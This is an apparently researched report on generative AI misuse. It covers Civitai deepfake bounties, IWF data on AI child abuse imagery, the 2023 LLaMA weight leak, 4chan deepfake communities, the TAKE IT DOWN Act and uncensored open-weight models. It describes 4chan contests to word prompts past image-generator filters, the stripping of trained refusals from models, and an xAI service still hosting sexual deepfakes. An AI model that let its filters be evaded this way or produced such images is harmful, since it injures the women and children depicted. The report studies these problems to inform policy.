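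The true number of deepfake requests could be higher. The language model that helped classify the bounties would not process very explicit pictures, so the researchers gave it only the titles and descriptions of requests that Civitai had already rated NSFW. They would have missed any such request that identified its target only in a picture. They could also collect only bounties that were still public, not those that moderators had deleted. The data include the requests but not the finished adapters or images, so they don't show what anyone did with the results.

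Civitai enforced its rules inconsistently. It displayed a notice on some requests saying that images of real people had to be non-sexual and non-commercial, but 10 of the 24 NSFW deepfake requests lacked it. In August 2024, the site banned all bounties for depictions of real people, but new ones continued to appear.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai extended the ban to every model designed to depict a real person. Kamachee and colleagues report that users organised to save more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules also prohibited them, but some stayed online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The ban made the models harder to find for a while, but users still had the copies they had saved.

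### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK-based organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, has counted AI-generated material since 2023. According to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the IWF assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos as criminal in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and the IWF's totals imply that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

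The number of AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse found by the IWF then rose again, from 4,512 in all of 2025 to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). By October, children had also made more reports in 2026 about faked or manipulated sexual images of themselves than in all of 2025 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). They made these reports to Report Remove, a service that helps young people in the UK get such images taken down.

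Developers released several open-source video models in 2025, which IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes as "instantly becoming popular with bad actors". It suggests the models may have contributed to the rise in videos, as offenders switched from still images. The timing is consistent with this, but the IWF doesn't keep records of the switch and relies on its analysts' accounts. The counts also depend on where analysts search and what the public reports, so they don't measure how much material exists. AI-generated files are still a comparatively small part of all the child abuse material the IWF deals with, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

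### Curating training data or staging the release

Developers can curate a model's training data, for example by removing sexual images. This is one of the few safeguards that remain when someone downloads the weights. But developers have to curate the data before anyone has seen what the finished model can do, and if they change the data later, they have to pay to train the model again.

Creţu and colleagues tested filters that remove pictures of children from a generator's training data. Removing only known abuse images isn't enough, because a generator may combine things it learned from separate pictures. They found that current filters give hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none. Even a perfect filter wouldn't protect an open-weight model, because someone with the weights can restore what the filter removed by fine-tuning the model.

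Creţu and colleagues ask whether a determined person can misuse a model. Kamachee and colleagues cite this work but still consider curation worthwhile, because they are asking how many people will misuse one. Many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, and an extra step may put them off. Kamachee and colleagues compare this with online piracy, where removing links to illegal copies from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though the copies were still available.

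Adapters weaken this argument. The extra step of fine-tuning deters people only if each of them has to take it, but one skilled user can fine-tune a model and share the adapter with thousands of others. Curation therefore works best when sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face refuse to host adapters that undo it. It does little when an unfiltered model of similar quality is already available.

Staged release can prevent users from adding their own adapters only while the developer hosts the generator. Once the developer publishes the weights, the only lasting benefit comes from changes it made based on what it learned while hosting. Stability AI might have learned from a hosted trial how many people wanted sexual images of celebrities, and could then have filtered the data and retrained the model before publishing anything. The company retrained the model only after version 1 was public.

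Both approaches have drawbacks for legitimate users. Staging makes them wait, and Kamachee and colleagues note that staging is harder for academics and small companies, which may not be able to afford to host a model. The drawbacks of curation last as long as the model does. Creţu and colleagues found that models trained without pictures of children had more trouble generating playgrounds. They also had more trouble generating young women when asked for a "woman" or "mother". Removing all sexual images also affects adults who want to make lawful erotic content. On Civitai, these adults may outnumber people seeking abusive content, since only about 1% of the NSFW bounties were identifiable requests for deepfakes.

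## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

In February 2023 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, offered the weights of its new language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on 4chan. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Jack Clark, who had helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, saw it as AI's first "lab leak". In *Import AI 320*, he called it an "uncontrolled experiment" that would teach researchers how models spread.

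### From an application form to 4chan

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company argued that few researchers could afford to train or run large language models, which held back work on problems such as bias and misinformation. It said smaller models that performed well would let more researchers take part. To "prevent misuse", Meta allowed only noncommercial research and decided case by case who could have the weights. Universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply.

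Applicants filled in a Google form. According to *LLaMA*, the instructions that came with Meta's code for the model, they would then receive an email with a signed link, a web address that itself authorises the download. Meta then relied on each recipient to keep the files private.

It's unclear how carefully Meta checked applicants. Clark wrote that Meta had sent the weights to "seemingly anyone with a .edu address", the kind American universities use. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cites Reddit users who said Meta had asked them few questions. The Guardian's *Will Meta's massive leak democratise AI* (2023) mentions complaints that the company favoured Western applicants. At the end of February, Clark offered to bet $100 that the weights would be on a file-sharing service within six months.

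The model files appeared online within days. According to Analytics India Magazine, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent in AI Chatbot General, a thread on 4chan's technology board where people tried out chatbots for role-play. People downloading a torrent share pieces of the file with one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The magazine dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, but The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and most other reports give Friday 3 March. An engineer told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched.

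Someone then proposed adding the torrent to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can propose such a change, but the page's owner decides whether to accept it. The proposal presented the torrent as a way to save bandwidth and included Meta's application form, apparently to mock the approval process.

### Meta's response

Meta could still cut off downloads from its own servers. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who published his account as shawwn (2023), began downloading the torrent and saw that it would take more than 16 hours. He found the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker among the first files to arrive. The leaker had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and Presser had the model running within about half an hour. He shared the link publicly, and Meta disabled it within two hours.

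Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the files to Cloudflare, which didn't charge for each download, and changing his download script to fetch them from there. Meta could cancel the link it had issued but had no similar control over Presser's copy or the torrent.

The company also sent takedown requests. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced that Meta had asked the site to remove one page, and invited both sides to discuss it in public. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, asked GitHub to remove Presser's script. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories (project pages) because Meta said that most copies of the script also infringed its rights. Removing the script made the model harder to find but did not affect the copies of the model people already had.

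A Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy to Vice, saying that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that Meta continued to share LLaMA with approved researchers.

On 6 June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models could help research and competition, but accused Meta of releasing LLaMA with "seemingly minimal" protections. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) reproduces the letter, in which the senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and whether it had assessed the risk of a leak.

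The senators also complained that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The model that approved researchers received before the leak would write such messages too, because it was a "raw" model that Meta had trained to continue text and had not fine-tuned as a chatbot.

### Why one recipient was enough

If an approved user of a hosted model breaks the rules, the developer can close that account without affecting other users. But an approved user who has the weights can release the model to the public, so access stays restricted only as long as every recipient follows the rules.

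Keeping the weights from leaking quickly becomes difficult as the number of recipients grows. Suppose each recipient independently leaks the weights with probability p. The chance that none of n recipients leaks them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table gives results for invented values of p, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak if p = 0.01% | Chance of a leak if p = 0.1% | Chance of a leak if p = 1% |
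|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking a model, sharing it with 100 people carries about a 10% risk of a leak. With 1,000 recipients, a leak is more likely than not, and each recipient would have to be about ten times less likely to leak the model to bring the risk back down to 10%.

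Recipients aren't equally reliable. A single recipient who intends to leak the model makes a leak almost certain, however trustworthy the others are, so vetting matters most for the least trustworthy applicant. A leak also becomes more likely over time, because every recipient has to keep the files safe for as long as the restriction is meant to last.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had two advantages over Meta's. By August 2019 it had shared the full model with only four research organisations, although several people at each may have had access. It also published the smaller versions first. Meta offered all four sizes of LLaMA at once, so the leak included the largest.

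Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both approaches. He said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Honest researchers without approval had to either wait or use a pirated copy, while people who didn't care about the licence could start immediately.

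Stella Biderman, who directed the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that leaks make companies less willing to trust academics with their models. If so, the leak may have reduced future access for the researchers Meta was trying to help.

### Laptops, Alpaca and Llama 2

On 8 March The Verge reported that most people still couldn't use LLaMA. It took technical skill to set up, and Biderman called the computing power it needed the "number one constraint". Meta's default settings also made the model ramble and repeat itself. According to Presser, many Twitter users had dismissed it as poor until he changed a few of these settings.

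The hardware constraint weakened two days later, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that ran LLaMA on ordinary computers without specialised processors. Rounding the weights made this easier by reducing the memory needed. The 7-billion-weight model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but only about 3.5 at half a byte. Clark's newsletter soon reported that the two smaller models ran on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory. Someone had also got the smallest running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, though it took ten seconds to produce each token (a word or part of a word).

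The smaller models were less capable than the 65-billion-weight version, which still needed expensive hardware. But Clark thought that once people could run powerful models on laptops, it was "basically 'game over'" for attempts to control them.

On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* that others could turn LLaMA into something like a chatbot for less than $600. They fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. In a preliminary test with single questions, the resulting model behaved much like text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's hosted models. A week earlier, Presser had guessed that someone might build a personal ChatGPT from LLaMA in a year or two. Alpaca was cruder than ChatGPT, but much less awkward to use than the raw model.

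The Stanford group also put a demonstration of Alpaca online and took it down on 21 March, about a week after its release. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the group's reasons as "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". The code stayed public, so anyone with LLaMA's weights could still follow the group's method.

Meta released a successor, Llama 2, on 18 July and no longer limited access to researchers. In *Llama 2*, Meta invited "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes" to download models with up to 70 billion weights, including versions fine-tuned for chat. Users still had to submit a request and accept a licence, which now permitted many commercial uses.

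The leak may have made this decision easier. Anyone could already obtain the first LLaMA, so publishing its successor added less risk than it would have in February. But Meta had other reasons to favour open models. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported that the company had no plans to end its open research after the leak, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist considered open models important to its commercial success. Nothing Meta published in 2023 shows that it would have kept Llama 2 restricted if LLaMA hadn't leaked.

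### The predicted wave of spam and phishing

When news of the leak broke, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people on Twitter to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The concern was plausible, because someone with LLaMA could generate thousands of tailored messages without a company monitoring them. Presser thought the benefits would be at least ten times greater than the harms, but he could also imagine a model that telephoned elderly people all day to trick them out of their bank details.

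Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubted that the leak would lead to a wave of malicious use. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they noted that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They argued that the expensive part of spamming is finding the few people who will fall for a scam, rather than writing messages. Some spammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible people reply. They proposed treating the leak as a test and reconsidering the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months.

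When Blumenthal and Hawley looked for examples of harm three months later, the misuse of LLaMA they could cite was that people had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also mentioned that Alpaca had given false and troubling answers. They wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" criminals adopting LLaMA for spam and cybercrime. The senators wanted to criticise Meta and would probably have mentioned a known phishing campaign, so the omission is fair evidence that no large one had been publicly traced to LLaMA by June.

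A lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody used LLaMA for spam. A company that hosts a model can trace phishing emails written with it to an account, but with a leaked model, investigators usually have only the emails. Software that detects machine-written text is unreliable, and even a perfect detector wouldn't show whether the text came from LLaMA, GPT-J or ChatGPT. To confirm that a spammer used LLaMA, investigators would probably need the sender's computer or a confession. An increase in phishing wouldn't be proof either, since criminals could have used any of these models or none.

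Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this objection. They thought widespread malicious use would have come to light, because journalists had already found many cases of harmless or merely dishonest use, such as students cheating on homework and a science fiction magazine receiving floods of machine-written stories. But teachers and editors read such texts closely and have a reason to report them. A reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, replied that the biggest risk came from large operations whose text nobody recognises as machine-written, and that these were probably the majority.

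The leak therefore counts against predictions of an immediate and obvious wave of abuse, but it provides little evidence about quieter misuse. That evidence also covers only the raw model and its earliest offshoots, before people had built many of the uncensored models that later circulated.

### Marked copies, encryption and hosted research

After the leak, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* suggested that AI developers learn from film studios, which put hidden marks in the copies they send to critics before a film's release. A developer could change the weights in each copy slightly, without noticeably affecting the model's answers, and record who received which version. Or it could train each copy to give an unusual response to a secret phrase. If a copy leaked, the developer could use the mark to identify the recipient.

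A mark can't undo a leak, so it helps only if the fear of being caught makes recipients more careful, which would lower p in the calculation above. A leaker may be able to damage the mark by fine-tuning the model or rounding its weights, and a thief could steal and leak an innocent recipient's copy.

The LLaMA torrent already contained something like a mark. It included a link, and Presser thought that Meta could identify the leaker by comparing it with the links it had sent to applicants. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source. The possibility of being traced didn't prevent the leak, but the leaker may not have known that the link was in the files. Telling recipients in advance that their copies are marked might be a stronger deterrent.

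The French company Mistral has since used marked copies, and one of them leaked even though Mistral had shared the model with customers rather than with a large group of academics. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, and links to it spread on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model built by further training Llama 2. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access and said that the leaked copy was watermarked. He didn't say whether Mistral used the watermark to find the source.

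The newsletter also suggested encrypting the weights. Ordinary encryption protects a file from someone who intercepts it, but an approved recipient needs the key to run the model and can leak the decrypted version. Preventing that requires running the model while it stays encrypted, which is still practical only for models far smaller than the smallest LLaMA.

Meta took a simpler precaution with Llama 2, warning users that download links would expire after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. Expiring links would have made it harder for Presser to reuse the leaker's link, but they wouldn't have stopped the torrent. By the time of Llama 2, they hardly mattered for secrecy, because almost anyone could request a link.

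The senators asked whether Meta had considered keeping the weights private and letting researchers use LLaMA through an API or in a "sandbox", a restricted environment on Meta's computers. This would have prevented an approved researcher from leaking the weights by sharing a downloaded copy, but it would also have restricted the research. Researchers can't study the weights or try a new training method through an API that returns only text, and a sandbox allows only the experiments that its owner supports. Researchers would also have relied on Meta to pay for the computing, although one purpose of LLaMA was to help them work independently of large companies.

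Developers have since used gated hosting for models they consider dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic limited its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Outsiders gained access and could use the model, but they did not obtain its weights.

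## Sexual deepfakes on 4chan, 2024 to 2026

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media and drew millions of views. The people who made them probably used hosted image generators, so they didn't need leaked or published model weights. Researchers have since studied how 4chan users produce sexual deepfakes and how they respond when a company tightens its filters, a country passes a law or a site shuts down.

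### The Taylor Swift images

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the images to a 4chan thread where users competed to get past the filters on hosted image generators. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) describes daily competitions that had gone on for weeks, in which users looked for wording that would produce sexual images of singers, politicians and other famous women. Posters in the thread encouraged others to try OpenAI's DALL-E and two Microsoft products, Designer and Bing Image Creator. The only prize was praise from other users, who also asked each other how they had made their images. One user complained that a generator had shown a celebrity in a swimsuit rather than naked, which suggests that the filters still worked some of the time.

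Graphika inferred where the images came from by the order in which they appeared. According to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024), the first explicit AI image of Swift appeared in the thread on 6 January, 11 days before such images reached Telegram and 12 days before they reached X. Someone could have shared an earlier copy in a private group, so Graphika said only that the images probably originated on 4chan.

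It's less certain which generator produced the Swift images. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that people on 4chan and in a Telegram channel had been using Microsoft's Designer to make sexual images of celebrities. OpenAI told The New York Times that nobody had made the Swift images with its tools. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reported a narrower denial that covered only ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, which wouldn't rule out another company's product that ran on an OpenAI model. Microsoft said it was investigating, added protections to Designer within days of 404 Media's first report, and warned that repeat offenders could lose access.

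As the host, Microsoft could make this change for every user at once, but it acted only after the images had spread. X had to block searches for Swift's name for several days while it removed copies. Many actresses, singers and politicians appeared in the same 4chan community more often than Swift did, and few victims of such images have a devoted fan base to defend them. Cristina López G., a Graphika analyst, warned that the thread's users treated each new restriction as "just another obstacle" to beat. A staged release might have exposed the weak filters earlier, but only if the testers had tried to bypass them as persistently as people who were doing it for fun.

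A host also has to want to stop the abuse. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that explicit images remained on xAI's hosted service despite the company's promises to improve.

### How researchers studied the forums

Three later studies looked at the people making and requesting these images. Medeiros and colleagues collected comments from a long-running deepfake community on /b/, 4chan's general board, and posts from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content. In *High risk, small platforms*, Oehmig (2026) analysed 4chan posts for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and online abuse. Graphika studied 4chan again during the 2026 Winter Olympics, and its report *Abusing Athletes* (López G.) described how users there targeted five female athletes.

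| Study | Material | Period | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medeiros and colleagues | 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit | 9 June to 21 November 2025 | Archived threads from one community on /b/, and everything posted on six Reddit forums |
| Oehmig | 7,616 English-language posts on 4chan | 1 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 | Posts containing words such as "deepfake" |
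| López G. | Examples from 4chan threads, with no overall count | 2026 Winter Olympics | Posts about the five athletes |

Medeiros and colleagues labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand, noting what each person was doing and which tools they mentioned. They then used software to label the rest and checked it on another 200 comments. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.92 for tools, 0.85 for the person's role and 0.68 for what they were doing. It missed labels more often than it added false ones, so most of the study's counts are probably too low.

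Neither Medeiros and colleagues nor Oehmig looked at any images, so they could record what people said they had made or wanted but couldn't check the results. Oehmig also couldn't always tell whether a post was about a real woman or a cartoon character.

### From hosted tools to adapters

About 12% of the 4chan comments that Medeiros and colleagues studied mentioned a tool or other resource for making images. LoRA adapters had the most mentions, at 13,834, followed by models with 10,009 and prompts with 6,209. Commercial "nudifying" services, which undress the person in a photograph for a fee, had only 284. Users also liked adapters more than these services, with about 90% of reactions to a shared adapter being positive, while 30% of reactions to links for commercial services were negative.

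The researchers followed links in the community's guides and found 156 adapters that reproduced the likenesses of 141 famous women. They found no adapters of men. Many of the guides had disappeared by the time the researchers submitted their study.

Athletes became targets in the same way. López G. found users requesting or sharing adapters that they said could produce sexual images of four of the five Olympians. One link led to adapters for three of them and for a news anchor from Missouri, which shows that a person needs little fame to become a target.

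López G. attributes the change in methods partly to easier access to AI tools and partly to stronger moderation of mainstream models. If that's right, the filters that companies added after 2024 made their products less useful to these users. Some then moved to models they ran on their own computers. The report consists of selected examples, though, so it can't show how many users switched.

Other users still relied on hosted models. Grok accounted for 13% of the model mentions that Medeiros and colleagues counted on 4chan, and Stable Diffusion for 12%. Mentions of tools and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, which the researchers suggest may have been a delayed effect of Civitai's ban on models of real people. But Civitai introduced the ban in May and the researchers' data begin in June, so they could not compare mentions before and after it.

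On Reddit, people mainly promoted commercial services. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned at least one of 54 such services, and two-thirds of these included a referral link that could earn the poster free credits. In October 2025, the most frequently mentioned service changed its terms so that it could cancel users' credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and many of the rest were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other services. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025) reports that sellers were also active on 4chan, X and adult forums.

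These services may reach far more people than the adapters do. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that turn photographs of real people into nude images or videos, and estimated that they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Some people probably visited several sites, and some may have left without making anything, but even a small fraction of these visitors would outnumber the people training adapters on 4chan.

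### Skilled users and people who only ask

Medeiros and colleagues classed only 3,659 comments, or 1.3% of the total, as coming from "educators", who shared resources or answered questions about them. When one user asked how to make images of people they knew, another pointed to the community's guide and said they had already made adapters of every girl they knew.

Far more people asked for finished images. The researchers counted 17,702 such requests, of which only 62, or 0.4%, received a direct reply containing an image or a resource. The true share is probably higher, because someone could have posted the image without linking it to the request or sent it privately, and the software may have missed some replies. López G. also saw skilled users fulfilling requests on 4chan. Still, only 42% of the requests got a reply of any kind, so most people who asked in public seem to have received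 nothing.

Medeiros and colleagues think this may push people to learn how to make the images themselves. They could track only the 391 people who used a name. Of these, 172 posted generated images, and 71 of those had first appeared in the threads in another role. Forty of the 71 had exchanged posts with an educator before sharing images.

The researchers treat this as a reason to concentrate on educators. That seems sensible, because one guide can help many people, but the figures don't show that educators turned anyone into a creator. Frequent users are more likely both to meet an educator and to start posting images. The study doesn't report how many people met an educator and never made anything, which would be the natural comparison. Named users wrote only 4% of the comments and may not be typical.

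Creators gained status from their work. In Oehmig's sample, users called them "wizards", and the short form "wiz" appeared 777 times. Some people offered "praise and adoration" in return for an image, much as players in the 2024 competitions had praised each other's results. About 38% of the posts contained a phrase associated with requests, such as "make her", though people offering to make images used the same phrases. Oehmig had selected posts about deepfakes, so this percentage doesn't describe 4chan as a whole. Some users claimed that women who post photographs of themselves have consented to deepfakes. Others wanted revenge, including one who asked for images of a woman and her daughter to get back at the woman's husband.

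The targets differed from board to board. On /b/, Medeiros and colleagues counted 6,098 comments requesting celebrities and 190 requesting private individuals. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on another 4chan board, "Adult Requests", and found that 86% asked for fake sexual images of real people. Most of these targets seemed to be private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Cui and colleagues also describe a spread from celebrities to ordinary people.

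Some of the material involved children. Medeiros and colleagues flagged 4,153 comments that referred to minors. Most of these described adult celebrities as if they were underage, or discussed people just above or below 18. The researchers reported the thread to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the US House on 28 April 2025 and became law on 19 May. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people online without their consent, whether the images are real or computer-generated. Since 19 May 2026, public websites that host users' content have had to let victims request the removal of such images, and to take them down within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rules.

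The Act covers people who publish the images and sites that host them. Medeiros and colleagues point out that it leaves out people who request images, teach others to make them or distribute the tools. Someone can share an adapter of a real woman's face without breaking this law, as long as they don't publish a sexual image made with it. The UK has gone further by making it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes.

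4chan users had noticed the gaps. One said they shared images in private groups because that "isn't technically covered in the law". Another asked whether police had arrested anyone for posting, and was told they hadn't and people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day. Oehmig also found hundreds of posts mentioning private chat apps, where outsiders are much less likely to see an image and report it.

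Removal requests are poorly suited to 4chan. The site explains how to submit them, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that its posts disappear within days. A victim may not learn of an image until the thread is gone, and other users may have saved it by then.

### A new law and a shutdown in 2025

A week after the House vote, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, closed permanently. It said a "critical service provider" had withdrawn its service. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether these two events reduced activity elsewhere. They treated the events as one because they happened so close together. They collected 48 weeks of data, up to the end of September 2025, from 4chan and two large pornography sites that they called Website A and Website B.

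The researchers used a method called synthetic control, because traffic to a whole site can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the events, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. For each deepfake section, they looked for a weighted mix of the same site's other pornography sections that had closely matched its activity before the events, and used that mix to estimate what its activity would have been if the events hadn't happened. Suppose that 70% of the posts in one section plus 30% of those in another had tracked the deepfake section for months before the events. If that sum is 600 in a later week and the deepfake section receives 700 posts, the estimated effect for that week is 100 extra posts.

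To see whether such a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as though the events had affected that section instead. On Website A, the deepfake section departed from its estimate more than any of the 26 ordinary sections did, after allowing for how well each estimate had fitted before the events. If the events had made no difference, the deepfake section would have had a 1 in 27 chance of showing the largest departure (p = 0.037).

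| Site and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference from the estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, AI and other fakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, AI and other fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
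| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Contributors counted as newly active if they posted after two months without posting. 4chan's users are anonymous, so the researchers couldn't count contributors there. Instead, they used the total number of posts on Adult Requests as a rough measure of demand for deepfakes.

Activity rose in three of the five sections, and none showed a statistically significant fall. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the shutdown mostly moved activity to other sites. There is good evidence that activity didn't collapse, but it's harder to tell whether the two events caused the increases.

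On Website A, activity began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, more than a month before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to a March deadline in Britain for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. The 4chan result is also hard to interpret because an incident took the site offline from 14 to 25 April, and activity was still recovering when the House voted. With only ten sections in the comparison, the lowest possible p-value was 0.100, which most researchers wouldn't consider significant.

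The increase was also probably too large to come entirely from displaced users. MrDeepfakes received about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. Some of its new contributors may have come from MrDeepfakes, but the researchers didn't track individuals between sites. Better image and video models could also have increased activity in the deepfake sections without affecting other pornography, and this method can't distinguish that from the effects of the law.

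The researchers saw no sign that any of the three sites was removing deepfakes under the Act, but the removal requirement took effect almost eight months after their data ended. They therefore tested how people responded to a new criminal law and a prominent closure, not whether compulsory removal works.

Shutting down one site has moved users to another before. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. But authorities and companies can make these sites harder to run. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized the domain names of 12 deepfake sites that showed more than 1,200 people (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). Two weeks later, *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) described research that found Cloudflare, Google and Proton were among the main companies providing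 technical services to such sites. If many sites depend on the same few companies, those companies could disrupt many sites at once, leaving users with fewer places to go than when only MrDeepfakes closed.

### After 4chan closed Adult Requests

4chan abruptly closed Adult Requests in May 2026, the month the Act's removal requirement took effect. In September, Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reported that discussion of image generation had increased on the site's Technology board. Open Measures, which makes software for tracking harmful content online, searched that board for 41 terms, including the names of models and techniques. More than 36,000 posts made between 20 May and 8 September contained at least one of the terms. The daily number of these posts rose in late June and spiked in early August.

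A count like this can show when people talked more about a subject, but not why. A post asking how to draw a landscape would match the same terms as one planning to abuse a classmate, and Open Measures says that the posts ranged from benign to malicious. It also ran searches that required sexual terms, and the matching posts often increased at the same times as the general discussion. In the threads it read, the guides rarely mentioned sexual images of real people, but the replies often came from users who wanted to make them.

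This is good evidence that some people on the Technology board wanted to create deepfakes. It doesn't show that they came from Adult Requests, because 4chan's users are anonymous and the published counts begin after the closure. The rise in late June also came about a month after the closure, so a popular new model could have caused it. A stronger test would be to run the same search over the months before May and on boards that the closure shouldn't have affected, much as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared sections of the same site.

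The Technology board doesn't seem to have simply replaced Adult Requests. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had collected nearly 500,000 posts from the old board over 48 weeks, or about 10,300 a week. The Technology board's 36,000 posts average about 2,250 a week, less than a quarter as many, and many of them had nothing to do with deepfakes. The remaining users may have given up, moved to other boards or websites, or gone to private chats that neither study covered.

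Even a real fall in posts wouldn't necessarily mean fewer images. On Adult Requests, a person who wanted a deepfake usually had to ask for it in public, and might have to ask again for the next one. Someone who learns to run a model at home can make hundreds without posting anything, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't apply until they publish one.

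## Copies of open-weight language models with safeguards removed

People who run a language model at home can choose an "uncensored" version that rarely refuses requests. Other people make these versions by removing a model's trained refusals, then publish the altered weights. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« Il fera tout ce que vous lui demanderez »* that uncensored versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 spread on Hugging Face in August 2026, soon after the model's release.

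A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has to consider how easily people would find an uncensored version.

### How 10a Labs counted the models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed account of who makes these models and what others build with them. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, associated with uncensored models, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and returned 17,727 repositories. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 then sorted them into categories and rejected 30% as irrelevant, which left 12,360.

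| Type of repository | What it contains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | A model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy | An existing uncensored model, repackaged to run on ordinary computers | 8,164 |
| Merge | A blend of an uncensored model with other models | 547 |
| Dataset | Training data that GPT-5 classed as malicious | 178 |

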